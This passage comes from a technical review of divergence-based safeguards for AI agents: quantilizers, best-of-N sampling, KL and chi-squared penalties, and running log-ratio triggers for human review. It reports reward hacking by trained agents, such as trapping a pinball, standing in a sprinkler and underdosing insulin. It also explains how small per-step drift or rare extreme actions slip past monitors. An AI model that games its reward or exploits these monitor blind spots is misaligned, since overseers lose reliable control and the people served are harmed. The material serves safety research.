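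The trigger relies on the imitation policy being the safe one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a similar bound without assuming which model is safer. With two models, the method picks one at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the lower of the two models' probabilities for it, divided by their average. It abstains after R rejections. For any set of harmful outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the safer model's probability of producing one.

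With R = 1, the method would give each of the support desk's actions the smaller of its two probabilities. It would close 1% of tickets and abstain on 34%. Sending the abstentions to a person would create almost the same workload as the trigger with a limit of 10. The method depends on overlap between the models, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. With only two models, a malicious one could force constant abstention. Similarly, an agent that always acts strangely would cause a trigger to send everything to review.

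### Setting the limit from records of harm

Taylor's bound leaves the choice of q to the operator. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a ratio limit using recorded outcomes of a safe policy. The operator states a tolerable level of risk, and the method calculates how far the new policy may depart from the safe one.

The method weights each record by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded action. In a thousand of the support desk's old tickets, about ten would be closed unsolved. Each of these would count 35 times when estimating the optimized policy's harm, giving about 3.5 units per ticket from closures. The method starts with a very strict limit and loosens it step by step, with a safety margin for the next, unseen case, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. It then reduces any of the new policy's probabilities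 that exceed the limit and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

If losses range from 0 to B and the tolerance is α, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen limit would shift, relative to its size, if one record changed. In a test that imitated the design of biological molecules, the share of unusable designs rose above 80% without a limit. Moderate limits even improved the results slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on unusable designs. The tolerances that did so were above 60%, which is acceptable for simulated molecules but would be absurd for customer accounts.

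An operator could use the same weighting to set a trigger's threshold and escalate actions above it. The resulting limit would often be looser than Taylor's worst case allows, but the guarantee would cover only recorded harms. It would also hold only on average across many situations, and Prinster and colleagues caution that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe. If the mix of situations changes, the operator may need to recalibrate the limit.

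### What the bound leaves out

Limiting unreviewed harm to a multiple of the imitation policy's harm gives little protection where that harm is already common. If staff quote the wrong refund deadline in 60% of replies, an agent that always quotes it has a ratio of 1.7 and passes any reasonable limit. The calculation also assumes β is known exactly, but in practice it is a learned prediction with errors.

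The bound does not cover harm that reviewers approve. With a limit of 10, the support desk's reviewers see every ticket the agent tries to close, and these tickets carry 3.51 units of potential harm. If reviewers wrongly approve a fifth of them, 0.70 units get through, ten times the unreviewed harm. Lowering the limit cannot reduce this harm, and may increase it if reviewers become careless as their queue grows.

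Long runs weaken the guarantee much more. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the ratios multiply too. If each ratio is at most 1/q, the ratio for n steps can reach (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.5, the ratio for ten steps can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If a fraudster asks for ten refunds in a row, staff who judge each request separately might approve each one half the time, while the agent approves every one. The ratio is 2 at each step, so a trigger with a limit of 2 never fires. The staff would approve all ten only once in 1,024 cases. If each refund does separate damage, the agent only doubles the expected damage, but if serious damage occurs only when all ten go through, the expected damage is 1,024 times as high. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Keeping the increase over ten steps to a factor of 10 would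 require a limit of about 1.26 per step, which would flag an action that the agent takes 65% of the time and people take half the time.

Earlier actions can also lead the agent into situations that the staff seldom face. The bound then depends on what the imitation policy would do in those situations, where the policy's expected harm may be far higher than on ordinary tickets.

### When imitation or pure optimization is safer

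The proof for the trigger assumed that harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered the case where a proxy reward can miss benefits as well as harms. Carey treats true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part. People may leave a requirement out of the proxy reward but usually meet it when they do the task themselves, so the theorems assume that the hidden part averages at least −k over human behavior. The strategy with the best guaranteed true reward then depends on how large the hidden part can be on a single action.

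| Hidden part of the true reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above zero | Quantilizing | E_Q[r] − k/q |
| Never below −c, with no upper limit | Optimization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | max r − c, or E_β[r] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | E_β[r] − k |

The first row is Taylor's original setting, in which an action's score can be too high but never too low. If the score can be too low by up to c, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. In the second row, no action can be more than c worse than its score, which limits how bad the highest-scoring action can be.

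The third row follows from an argument like the one for Taylor's optimality theorem. Any policy that differs from human behavior takes some action more often and another less often. The more frequent action could cause an enormous hidden loss, and the less frequent one could bring a hidden benefit that offsets the loss when people act. A policy that shifts probability from the beneficial action to the harmful one could then do arbitrarily badly. At the support desk, staff might occasionally phone a customer and uncover a fraud. If the score gives no credit for those calls, the agent may stop making them, and the trigger will not fire because the calls' log ratio is negative.

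Even in the first row, the best value of q may be 1, which is imitation. Suppose the desk's score overrates closing a ticket by v points and gets everything else right. Since staff close 1% of tickets, k = 0.01v. If v is below 3.8, closing a ticket is really worth more than a partial fix, and always closing has the best guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer has the best guarantee when v is between 3.8 and 5.8, and imitation does when v is above 5.8. For example, if closing a ticket unsolved is really worth −5, v is 10, and imitation guarantees 0.96 while the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 0.58. *When to use quantilization* likewise concludes that quantilizing is better than imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitation is the best choice otherwise.

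Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a misleading proxy reward:

- **Mountain Car:** The car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. An agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill. The experimenter supplied 901 human runs.
- **Hopper:** A one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The trained agent leaned until it fell over. Carey and a student volunteer supplied 3,835 runs.
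- **Video Pinball:** The proxy was the game's own score, but the designer did not want the ball trapped between two bumpers. The trained agent trapped it there. An existing dataset supplied 380 human runs.

The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human runs with the highest proxy rewards. They beat the reinforcement-learning agents in all three games, but they did somewhat worse than ordinary imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of runs did substantially better than imitation, while less selective ones improved little. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates these results.

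The theory also failed to predict which game would suit quantilizers. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, yet the clearest success was in Hopper. The guarantee describes an ideal quantilizer, whereas these agents were neural networks trained on a limited number of runs. The experiments were small, with five training runs for each method, and because they date from 2019 they provide little evidence about language-model agents. They do show that beating a badly behaved optimizer is easy, so quantilizers should be judged against plain imitation.

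### The cost in performance

Strong performance may require a q so small that the limit provides little safety. Suppose people would solve a certain chemistry problem once in a million attempts. An agent that solves it reliably must make at least one solution about a million times more likely, so its guarantee against unknown harm is a million times weaker than the imitation policy's. If people would cause a catastrophe once in ten billion attempts, the guarantee allows the agent to cause one as often as once in ten thousand.

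Defenders reply that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the people or models they imitate. They say quantilizers are useful when the imitation policy is safe and a modest improvement on it is enough. This defense is fair for quantilizers at a support desk, but anyone who makes it must accept that quantilizers will not give agents abilities far beyond those of people.

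A trigger sends rare actions to a reviewer instead of prohibiting them, so the agent can still propose the solution. The inequality behind the harm bound applies to any quantity that is never negative, so it also limits unreviewed success. With a ratio limit of 50, an agent's unreviewed success rate cannot exceed 50 times the imitation policy's. On the chemistry problem, that cap is 1 in 20,000, so a reliable agent would send nearly every solution to a chemist. On a task that people complete half the time, the same limit does not restrict the agent's success rate.

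### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws from β, is close to quantilizing with q = 1/N. It can return a response a only if a is among the draws, so the probability of returning a is at most the expected number of times a is drawn, which is Nβ(a). Expected harm is therefore at most N times that of the imitation policy, the same guarantee as the quantilizer's.

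With N = 10, the support desk's best-of-N agent would close 9.6% of tickets, offer a partial fix on 55.6% and solve 34.9%. Its proxy reward would be 1.49 and its expected harm 1.51, compared with 1.58 and 1.9 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-N also stays closer to the imitation policy on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the known upper limit on best-of-N's KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.40 nats for N = 10. The 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence is 2.30 nats, although both policies have the same ceiling on their probability ratios to the imitation policy.

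Raising N, the number of responses drawn, increases the possible harm much faster than the possible benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve. Even a perfect judge choosing among N of them gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations on average. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises this maximum gain from about 2.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, while the bound on harm rises from 10 to 1,000 times the imitation policy's harm.

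The same inequality helps explain why best-of-N can fail when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from β. Squared error is never negative, so its average under best-of-N is at most Nε², and the average size of the error is at most ε√N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, include a term of this form in their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good policy. Another term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. Beyond some value of N, the error term is larger than the other. They also prove that in some cases the shortfall itself grows in this way.

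Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can do worse than the best achievable result. In the worst case, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best achievable shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model eight times more accurate therefore reduces best-of-N's shortfall by a factor of four and the best achievable shortfall by a factor of eight. This disadvantage largely disappears if the good policy used for comparison also has a strict limit on its ratios to β.

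Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that penalizes the chi-squared divergence. The ratio of an action's probability to its probability under β then grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, rather than exponentially. For a fixed penalty, the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's accuracy stayed steady.

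The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is one of four patterns identified in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). A decline is not inevitable. Wahi gives the example of a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount, so its errors may be large but it still ranks the responses correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes the pattern on right-or-wrong questions to competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If the scores follow bell curves and those of wrong answers are more spread out, the highest-scoring answer in a large enough sample will probably be wrong, even if correct answers score higher on average.

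Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that earlier analyses judged best-of-N by the wrong measure. They use the win rate, which is how often one response beats another in a direct comparison, because developers usually train and test reward models on such comparisons. By this measure, earlier proposals to replace best-of-N are suboptimal. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking, but a simple variant provably eliminates this vulnerability while remaining optimal.

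An operator can also measure the turning point directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the reward model affects the average true quality of best-of-N only through the quality of the responses it places at each rank. One pool of scored responses with known quality is therefore enough to estimate this average for every N up to the size of the pool. Someone must first judge the quality of those responses, including the rare high-scoring ones that matter most at large N.

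## Which gap should be measured, and over how many steps?

Developers usually track average divergence, which can hide one rare and drastic action. A trigger that scores actions one at a time catches that action but can miss many small departures that add up to a large one. An operator therefore has to choose a measure and the number of steps it covers.

### Averages and rare actions

Suppose the support desk's agent differs from the imitation policy in two ways. The imitation policy uses each of two greetings half the time, while the agent uses the first one 90% of the time. The imitation policy also deletes a customer's account unprompted once in a million tickets, while the agent does so once in a thousand. The table gives the size of each difference, taken alone, by four measures.

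| Measure | Greeting | Unprompted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| χ² divergence | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Largest log ratio | 0.59 | 6.9 |

The deletion has a log ratio of 6.9 but adds only about 0.007 nats to the KL divergence. Everything else becomes slightly less probable, which lowers the total to 0.006 nats. The greeting's KL divergence is about sixty times as large, so by that measure it looks more serious than the deletion.

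The Jensen–Shannon divergence is even less sensitive. It compares each policy with the average of the two, so no ratio in it can exceed 2. *Sparse but Critical* uses it partly because extreme values cannot dominate the paper's statistics, but a trigger is meant to detect extreme values.

The χ² divergence averages the ratios themselves, so it ranks the deletion first. A ratio of 1,000 that occurs once in a thousand tickets adds 1 to the average. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a small language model five times with a χ² penalty and five times with a KL penalty, and had GPT-4o mini compare its answers with the base model's. With the χ² penalty, the trained model won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run. With the KL penalty, it won between 12% and 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

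But χ² is still an average. If the agent deleted accounts once in 100,000 tickets, ten times the human rate, the deletions would add only 0.0001 to χ². χ² is also hard to estimate, because a few enormous ratios can make up most of the total. To keep their estimates stable, Laidlaw and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values. An operator who copied this method for monitoring would throw out every unprompted deletion in the worked example, since they make up only 0.1% of what the agent does.

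### Scores with extreme errors

How much an agent can gain from rare actions depends on how large the errors in its score can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a small KL divergence gives no protection in the worst case, when the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy then beats the target while staying within the limit.

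One can build such a policy by raising the combined probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. Each scores at least t, so they add at least c to the average score. Suppose c is 10 and the base policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. With t at 1,000, the agent gives these responses 1% of its probability instead of one in a billion, and its divergence from the base policy is about 0.16 nats. With t at 100,000, it produces them once in 10,000 responses, and the divergence drops to 0.0025 nats. The gain in proxy reward is at least 10 in both cases. Almost all of the agent's responses stay the same, so its true reward can remain close to the base policy's.

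This happens because the KL divergence is an average. As it shrinks from 0.16 to 0.0025, the log ratio of the extreme responses rises from 16 to 25, so a trigger that scored whole responses would easily stop them. The χ² divergence also rises, from about 100,000 to 10 million. χ² avoids this weakness of KL because, as a step in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof shows, the gain in average proxy reward cannot exceed √χ² times that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If that standard deviation is finite, a small χ² allows only a small gain.

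When scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty increases the true reward indefinitely. They doubt that real errors are independent. Gao and colleagues measured a decline in gold reward with reward models of a kind that appears to be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this decline to dependence between the error and the true reward.

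In 2024 they tested two open reward models. The scores of random text and of responses written by a Llama model mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

The result is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. It is less reassuring about agents scored on the money they make. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and that capping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to consider huge gains and losses. The support desk's score has a natural maximum, so its agent cannot reach such extreme scores.

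### Drift that no single step reveals

Scoring single actions has the opposite weakness, because it can miss small differences that add up over many steps. In the diabetes simulation, the agent reads a patient's glucose level and sets the insulin dose. The base policy imitated a conventional automatic controller, not a person. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that saves money by usually giving slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its doses look similar to the base policy's at any one moment, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

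In an invented example, the base policy's doses follow a bell curve, and the agent's average dose is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The KL divergence is then 0.02 nats per dose. A single dose would have to be about 15 standard deviations below the base policy's average to reach a log ratio of 3, so the trigger never fires. After 100 doses, the patient has missed 20 standard deviations' worth of insulin.

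Comparing occupancy measures reveals this drift, because they include the glucose levels that the patient reaches as well as the doses. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that step-by-step comparison has this weakness in general. For KL, χ² and the other divergences in the same family, they construct an environment in which a policy improves its penalized proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their construction doubles a small probability. If the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving a good situation at each step and the agent has a 2% chance, the average stay falls from 100 steps to 50, but the KL divergence there is only 0.004 nats and the largest log ratio is 0.69.

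Their experiments compared penalties on the two kinds of divergence during training. Besides the traffic and diabetes simulations, the table covers an agent that set lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic and a robot that watered tomatoes. The pandemic agent's proxy reward ignored political costs. The robot's proxy also rewarded standing in a sprinkler, which made every tomato appear watered. Each figure is the median true reward from five runs at the best penalty strength, and higher is better.

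| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
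| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulation, penalizing divergence in actions prevented disaster but left the patient slightly worse off than under the base policy. Penalizing χ² divergence in occupancy closed about 86% of the performance gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the choice between penalizing actions and occupancy mattered much less.

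These results probably overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, and developers of a real system cannot observe it. The method was also sometimes unreliable. A variant that compared situations but not actions had a median of −1.34 in traffic with the KL penalty, but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly. The experiments tested penalties during training and did not use the occupancy gap to decide when to call a person.

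### Estimating the occupancy gap

A neural network policy gives its action probabilities directly, but no formula gives its occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the gap with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell which policy produced a given situation and action. Training takes four steps:

1. Run both policies and collect equal numbers of examples from each.
2. Train the discriminator to output a number d(s,a) that is high for the agent's examples and low for the base policy's. The loss is log(1 + e^−d) on the agent's examples and log(1 + e^d) on the base policy's.
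3. Average e^d − 1 over the agent's examples to estimate the χ² divergence.
4. Subtract a penalty based on d from the agent's reward, update the agent, and start again with fresh runs.

The loss is lowest when d equals the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. If 70 of 100 examples of some glucose level and dose came from the agent, the best estimate of the odds that the next one did too is 7 to 3. The logarithm of those odds is 0.85, which is also the log of how many times more often the agent reaches that combination. In the glucose simulation, the researchers could calculate the exact ratio for each glucose level, and the discriminator's output was close to it.

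A discriminator needs only records of what each policy did, so an operator could compare an agent directly with the staff's old tickets, without needing probabilities from any model. However, it needs many runs to detect a drift, and it flags a glucose level only after the patient has reached that level. A high output may also mean that the agent has encountered an unusual group of patients. A discriminator is therefore better suited to a weekly audit than to stopping a dose.

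Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when a language model only writes text, the occupancy KL equals the sum of the token-level KLs, with later tokens discounted equally in both. The proof relies on the fact that each partial text can arise from only one sequence of tokens. It does not cover an agent that uses tools or talks to customers, because such an agent can get different replies to the same action and can reach the same situation through different actions.

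### What the few divergent tokens do

The Qwen experiments show in the most detail where a trained language model departs from its original. The two models barely differed at most positions (over 83% with DAPO and 98% with SimpleRL). To find out how much the other positions matter, the researchers swapped tokens wherever the divergence exceeded a small threshold, putting the trained model's choices into the original model's answers and vice versa. The table counts only swaps that changed the token, on two years of a mathematics competition.

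| Year and method | Model writing the answer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | Original | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| 2024, DAPO | Original | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | Original | 13 (1.5%) | 5% | over 14% |
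| 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 13% | under 4% |
| 2025, DAPO | Original | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Reversing a few dozen token choices was enough to erase the whole accuracy gain from SimpleRL training. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of reversals, so the gain did not depend on a single token. Divergent positions were concentrated at the start of an answer and, to a lesser degree, at the end.

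A person asked to approve one of these tokens would have no basis for a decision. Many were ordinary function words, and the researchers found that the swapped tokens were mostly plausible and often interchangeable to a human reader, even though they led the reasoning to a different answer.

A trigger set at 3 nats would probably miss most of the divergent positions. At those positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The original model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of these tokens under DAPO and almost none under SimpleRL. A token with a 20% probability under the original model cannot have a log ratio above about 1.6 nats.

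The study also tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning the same 32-billion-parameter model on 42,000 examples shifted many more positions than reinforcement learning with DAPO did, and shifted them further. A large gap from an old reference model is therefore poor evidence that training for outcomes caused the change, because the model may have learned to imitate someone else. If the support desk's procedures change and developers train the agent on new tickets, they also need to update the imitation policy, or the trigger will flag the agent for following the new procedures.

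### From tokens to actions

A trigger should score the agent's actions rather than its wording, because the same action can be worded in many ways. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that carry it out. Suppose the staff close 1% of tickets unsolved and use 50 phrasings equally often, so each phrasing has a probability of 0.02%. An agent that also closes 1% of tickets unsolved, but always with the same one of those phrasings, has a log ratio of 3.9 on that phrasing and sets off the trigger. If the operator groups the 50 phrasings into one action, the log ratio is zero.

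Grouping actions never increases the KL divergence, but careless grouping can remove differences that matter. If "send a message" counts as a single action, then promising a refund counts the same as saying hello. Tool calls are the easiest to group because the command already specifies the action, such as closing a ticket or issuing a refund, and the amount of any refund. A person or another model has to sort free text into categories, and sorting mistakes cause errors in the log ratio.

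The operator can estimate a grouped probability by drawing many responses from the imitation policy and counting how many take the same action. A threshold of 3 nats requires fairly few draws, since it can only stop actions with a human probability below 5%. An action with a probability of 5% would be missing from only 0.6% of samples of 100 draws. Estimating the probability of a much rarer action takes far more draws, since an action with a probability of 1% would be missing from 37% of such samples.

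Hidden reasoning is harder to handle. Many models write out private reasoning before they act, but the staff's tickets contain nothing comparable, so an imitation policy trained on those tickets has no human examples of it to learn from. The operator could ignore the reasoning and compare only the final actions, but the agent's probability for an action then depends on when the operator measures it. Once the agent has concluded in its reasoning that it should close the ticket, its probability of doing so is near 1. The log ratio is then about 4.6, even if the agent closes only 1% of such tickets, just as the staff do. To estimate that 1%, the operator has to have the agent reason about the same ticket many times from scratch.

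Showing the agent's reasoning to the imitation policy creates the opposite problem. Given an argument for closing the ticket, the policy is likely to predict closing it, so the gap can disappear even when the reasoning was bad.

### Adding up the log ratios

To catch drift, a trigger can keep a running total of the log ratios over a series of actions:

L = Σ log[π(a|s) / β(a|s)]

e^L is how many times more likely the agent was than the imitation policy to take the whole series of actions. The customers' replies cancel out because the probability of a reply, given the conversation so far, is the same under both policies. The rule is to escalate when L reaches log(1/α), where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

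If the actions come from β, the total reaches that threshold with probability at most α, however long the run. This is because the average ratio under β is Σ β(a) × π(a)/β(a), which is at most 1. The running product of the ratios therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets. If the gambler stops on reaching $1,000, the average final amount cannot exceed $1, so the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 1,000. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this result, now known as Ville's inequality, to Ville's 1939 work. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

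The inequality covers every moment of the run, so the operator can check the total after each action without increasing the false-alarm rate. The threshold is often stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that a test designed for a 5% error rate might have an actual rate of, say, 3.2%. The paper shows how to lower the threshold when the number of steps has a fixed maximum, but the guarantee no longer holds if monitoring continues past that maximum.

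When the agent's own policy is acting, the total rises on average by the KL divergence at each step. The expected delay before an alarm is therefore roughly

log(1/α) / (KL divergence per step)

With α = 0.001, the threshold is 6.9 nats, and an agent that diverges by 0.05 nats per step reaches it after about 138 steps. The insulin agent, at 0.02 nats per dose, reaches it after about 345 doses, or two weeks at one dose an hour. A more sophisticated statistic would not help much. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) proves that the likelihood ratio accumulates evidence fastest on average among running measures with this kind of false-alarm guarantee.

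With a running total, the trigger would hold the fraudster's tenth refund in a row for review. The agent is twice as likely as the staff to approve each request, so each approval adds 0.69 nats, and the tenth brings the total to 6.93, just above the threshold of 6.91.

Measuring the gap over a whole run also extends the harm bound from single decisions to whole runs. If a run finishes without triggering review, the agent was less than 1/α times as likely as the imitation policy to produce it, where α is the limit on the false-alarm rate per run. Expected harm from unreviewed runs is therefore at most 1/α times the imitation policy's expected harm per run. This bound covers harm that takes several steps and harm in situations that the staff seldom reach. However, it is loose when false alarms are rare. With a false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000 runs, expected harm could be up to 1,000 times the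 imitation policy's. An operator who wants to lower that multiple to 20 can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run.

A running total should be paired with a threshold on single actions. The unprompted deletion has a log ratio of 6.9, exactly the threshold at α = 0.001. Each ordinary ticket before it lowers the total by about 0.001, so the first deletion leaves the total just short of the threshold. A second rule that stops any action above 3 nats would catch it.

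### Evidence from agents

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the same kind of accumulation on language-model agents, but did not compare the agents with people. Another model scores each step of a run, and the method estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It stops the run when that ratio becomes too large. Across six datasets and three agents, the method detected more failures than the alternatives and controlled false alarms better. On one dataset, stopping flagged runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

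Sadhuka and colleagues did not know the true ratio, so they estimated it with a classifier trained on past runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that an estimated ratio weakens the exact guarantee to one that holds with high probability over the sample of past runs. Sadhuka and colleagues set their threshold from a separate set of successful runs, and a strict limit on false alarms requires many of them. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, they need at least 59 successful runs. For a rate of 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

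A divergence trigger does not need this estimate when both models' probabilities for the same actions are available. Its guarantee is then exact, but only for an agent that acts exactly as β does. The staff do not, so the guarantee does not limit how often their own behavior would set off the alarm.

### Useful agents also cross the threshold

An agent that keeps diverging will eventually reach the threshold, whether it has become better or worse than the staff. At 0.98 nats per ticket, the support desk's agent would need about seven forgotten-password tickets to reach the threshold of 6.9. An agent that had learned the obscure repair instead would take just as long. After enough steps, the total shows only that the agent differs from the imitation policy, which its developers already knew from training it.

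The operator therefore has to decide when to reset the total to zero. A natural choice is after each unit within which harm can build up, such as one customer's conversation or one patient's treatment. With a reset after each of 10,000 daily conversations, an agent identical to the imitation policy would cause at most ten false alarms a day on average at α = 0.001. An agent that diverges by 0.05 nats per step would accumulate about 1 nat in a conversation of 20 steps and would seldom set off the alarm. If its small departures harm each customer slightly, the operator can detect them only by comparing the agent with the imitation policy across many conversations.

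Another option is to subtract a fixed allowance from the total at every step. This can only lower the total, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. With an allowance of 0.06 nats, the total would not climb for an agent that diverges by 0.05 nats per step, and the agent would trigger review only when it diverged more than usual. A person should check what the agent's usual departures are before the allowance is set, because it applies equally to harmful and useful habits.

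## How well has distance from a trusted policy detected bad behavior?

Distance from a trusted policy has separated good agents from bad ones on some tasks but done no better than chance on others. The most direct test, from 2022, evaluated whole policies rather than single decisions. Newer detectors for language models are more accurate, but they rely on more than distance, and some don't use a reference policy at all. The longest-running related practice is in chess, where officials compare a player's moves with a model of human play.

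### Polynomaly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of many sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Larger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and on four of the nine the change was abrupt. In the traffic simulation, small networks merged cars onto the highway normally, and only larger ones learned to block the on-ramp. Because the small networks' behavior gave little warning of this, the researchers built the Polynomaly benchmark, which tests whether a detector can identify bad policies without access to the true reward.

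The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. In each task this was a small or medium-sized network. One of the researchers labeled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark left out the ambiguous ones. Scoring a policy takes four steps:

1. Run the unknown policy from start to finish, 5 times in traffic or 32 times in a simulated pandemic.
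2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic, record the probabilities that the unknown policy and the trusted policy each give to the possible actions in the situation that the unknown policy has reached.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

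Pan and colleagues used two distances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which they define as

½ Σ [√π(a) − √τ(a)]²

where τ is the trusted policy. This is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no action in common. If the support staff's probabilities stand in for τ, the forgotten-password ticket has a Hellinger distance of 0.14 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.12.

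The researchers judged the scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50% on average. The pandemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, making 42 pairs. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked 19 of those pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 45.2%.

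| Task and flaw in the proxy reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck traffic: goals in the wrong proportions | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging traffic: goals in the wrong proportions | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
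| Merging traffic: speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Pandemic: political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

In the pandemic task, detection depended heavily on how the distances were combined. With the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence caught all six problematic policies but also flagged five of the seven acceptable ones. The range of Hellinger distances caught all six with one false alarm. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, so the problematic agents may have behaved like the trusted policy on most days and very differently on a few, which would raise the range but barely change the mean. In three of the four traffic tasks, however, the range did worse than the mean. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so an operator would have needed to know in advance which detector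 to use.

The samples were also small. The best traffic result, 88.9%, comes from only three acceptable policies, each of which appears in a third of the pairs.

Polynomaly differs from a divergence trigger in two ways. Its trusted policy was a small trained agent, not a model of people. The traffic simulator included a standard model of human driving, but that model controlled the other cars. Polynomaly also scored each policy over several complete runs, and a detector that can tell a bad driver from a good one that way may still be unable to identify when a human should have taken over.

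### Detectors for language models

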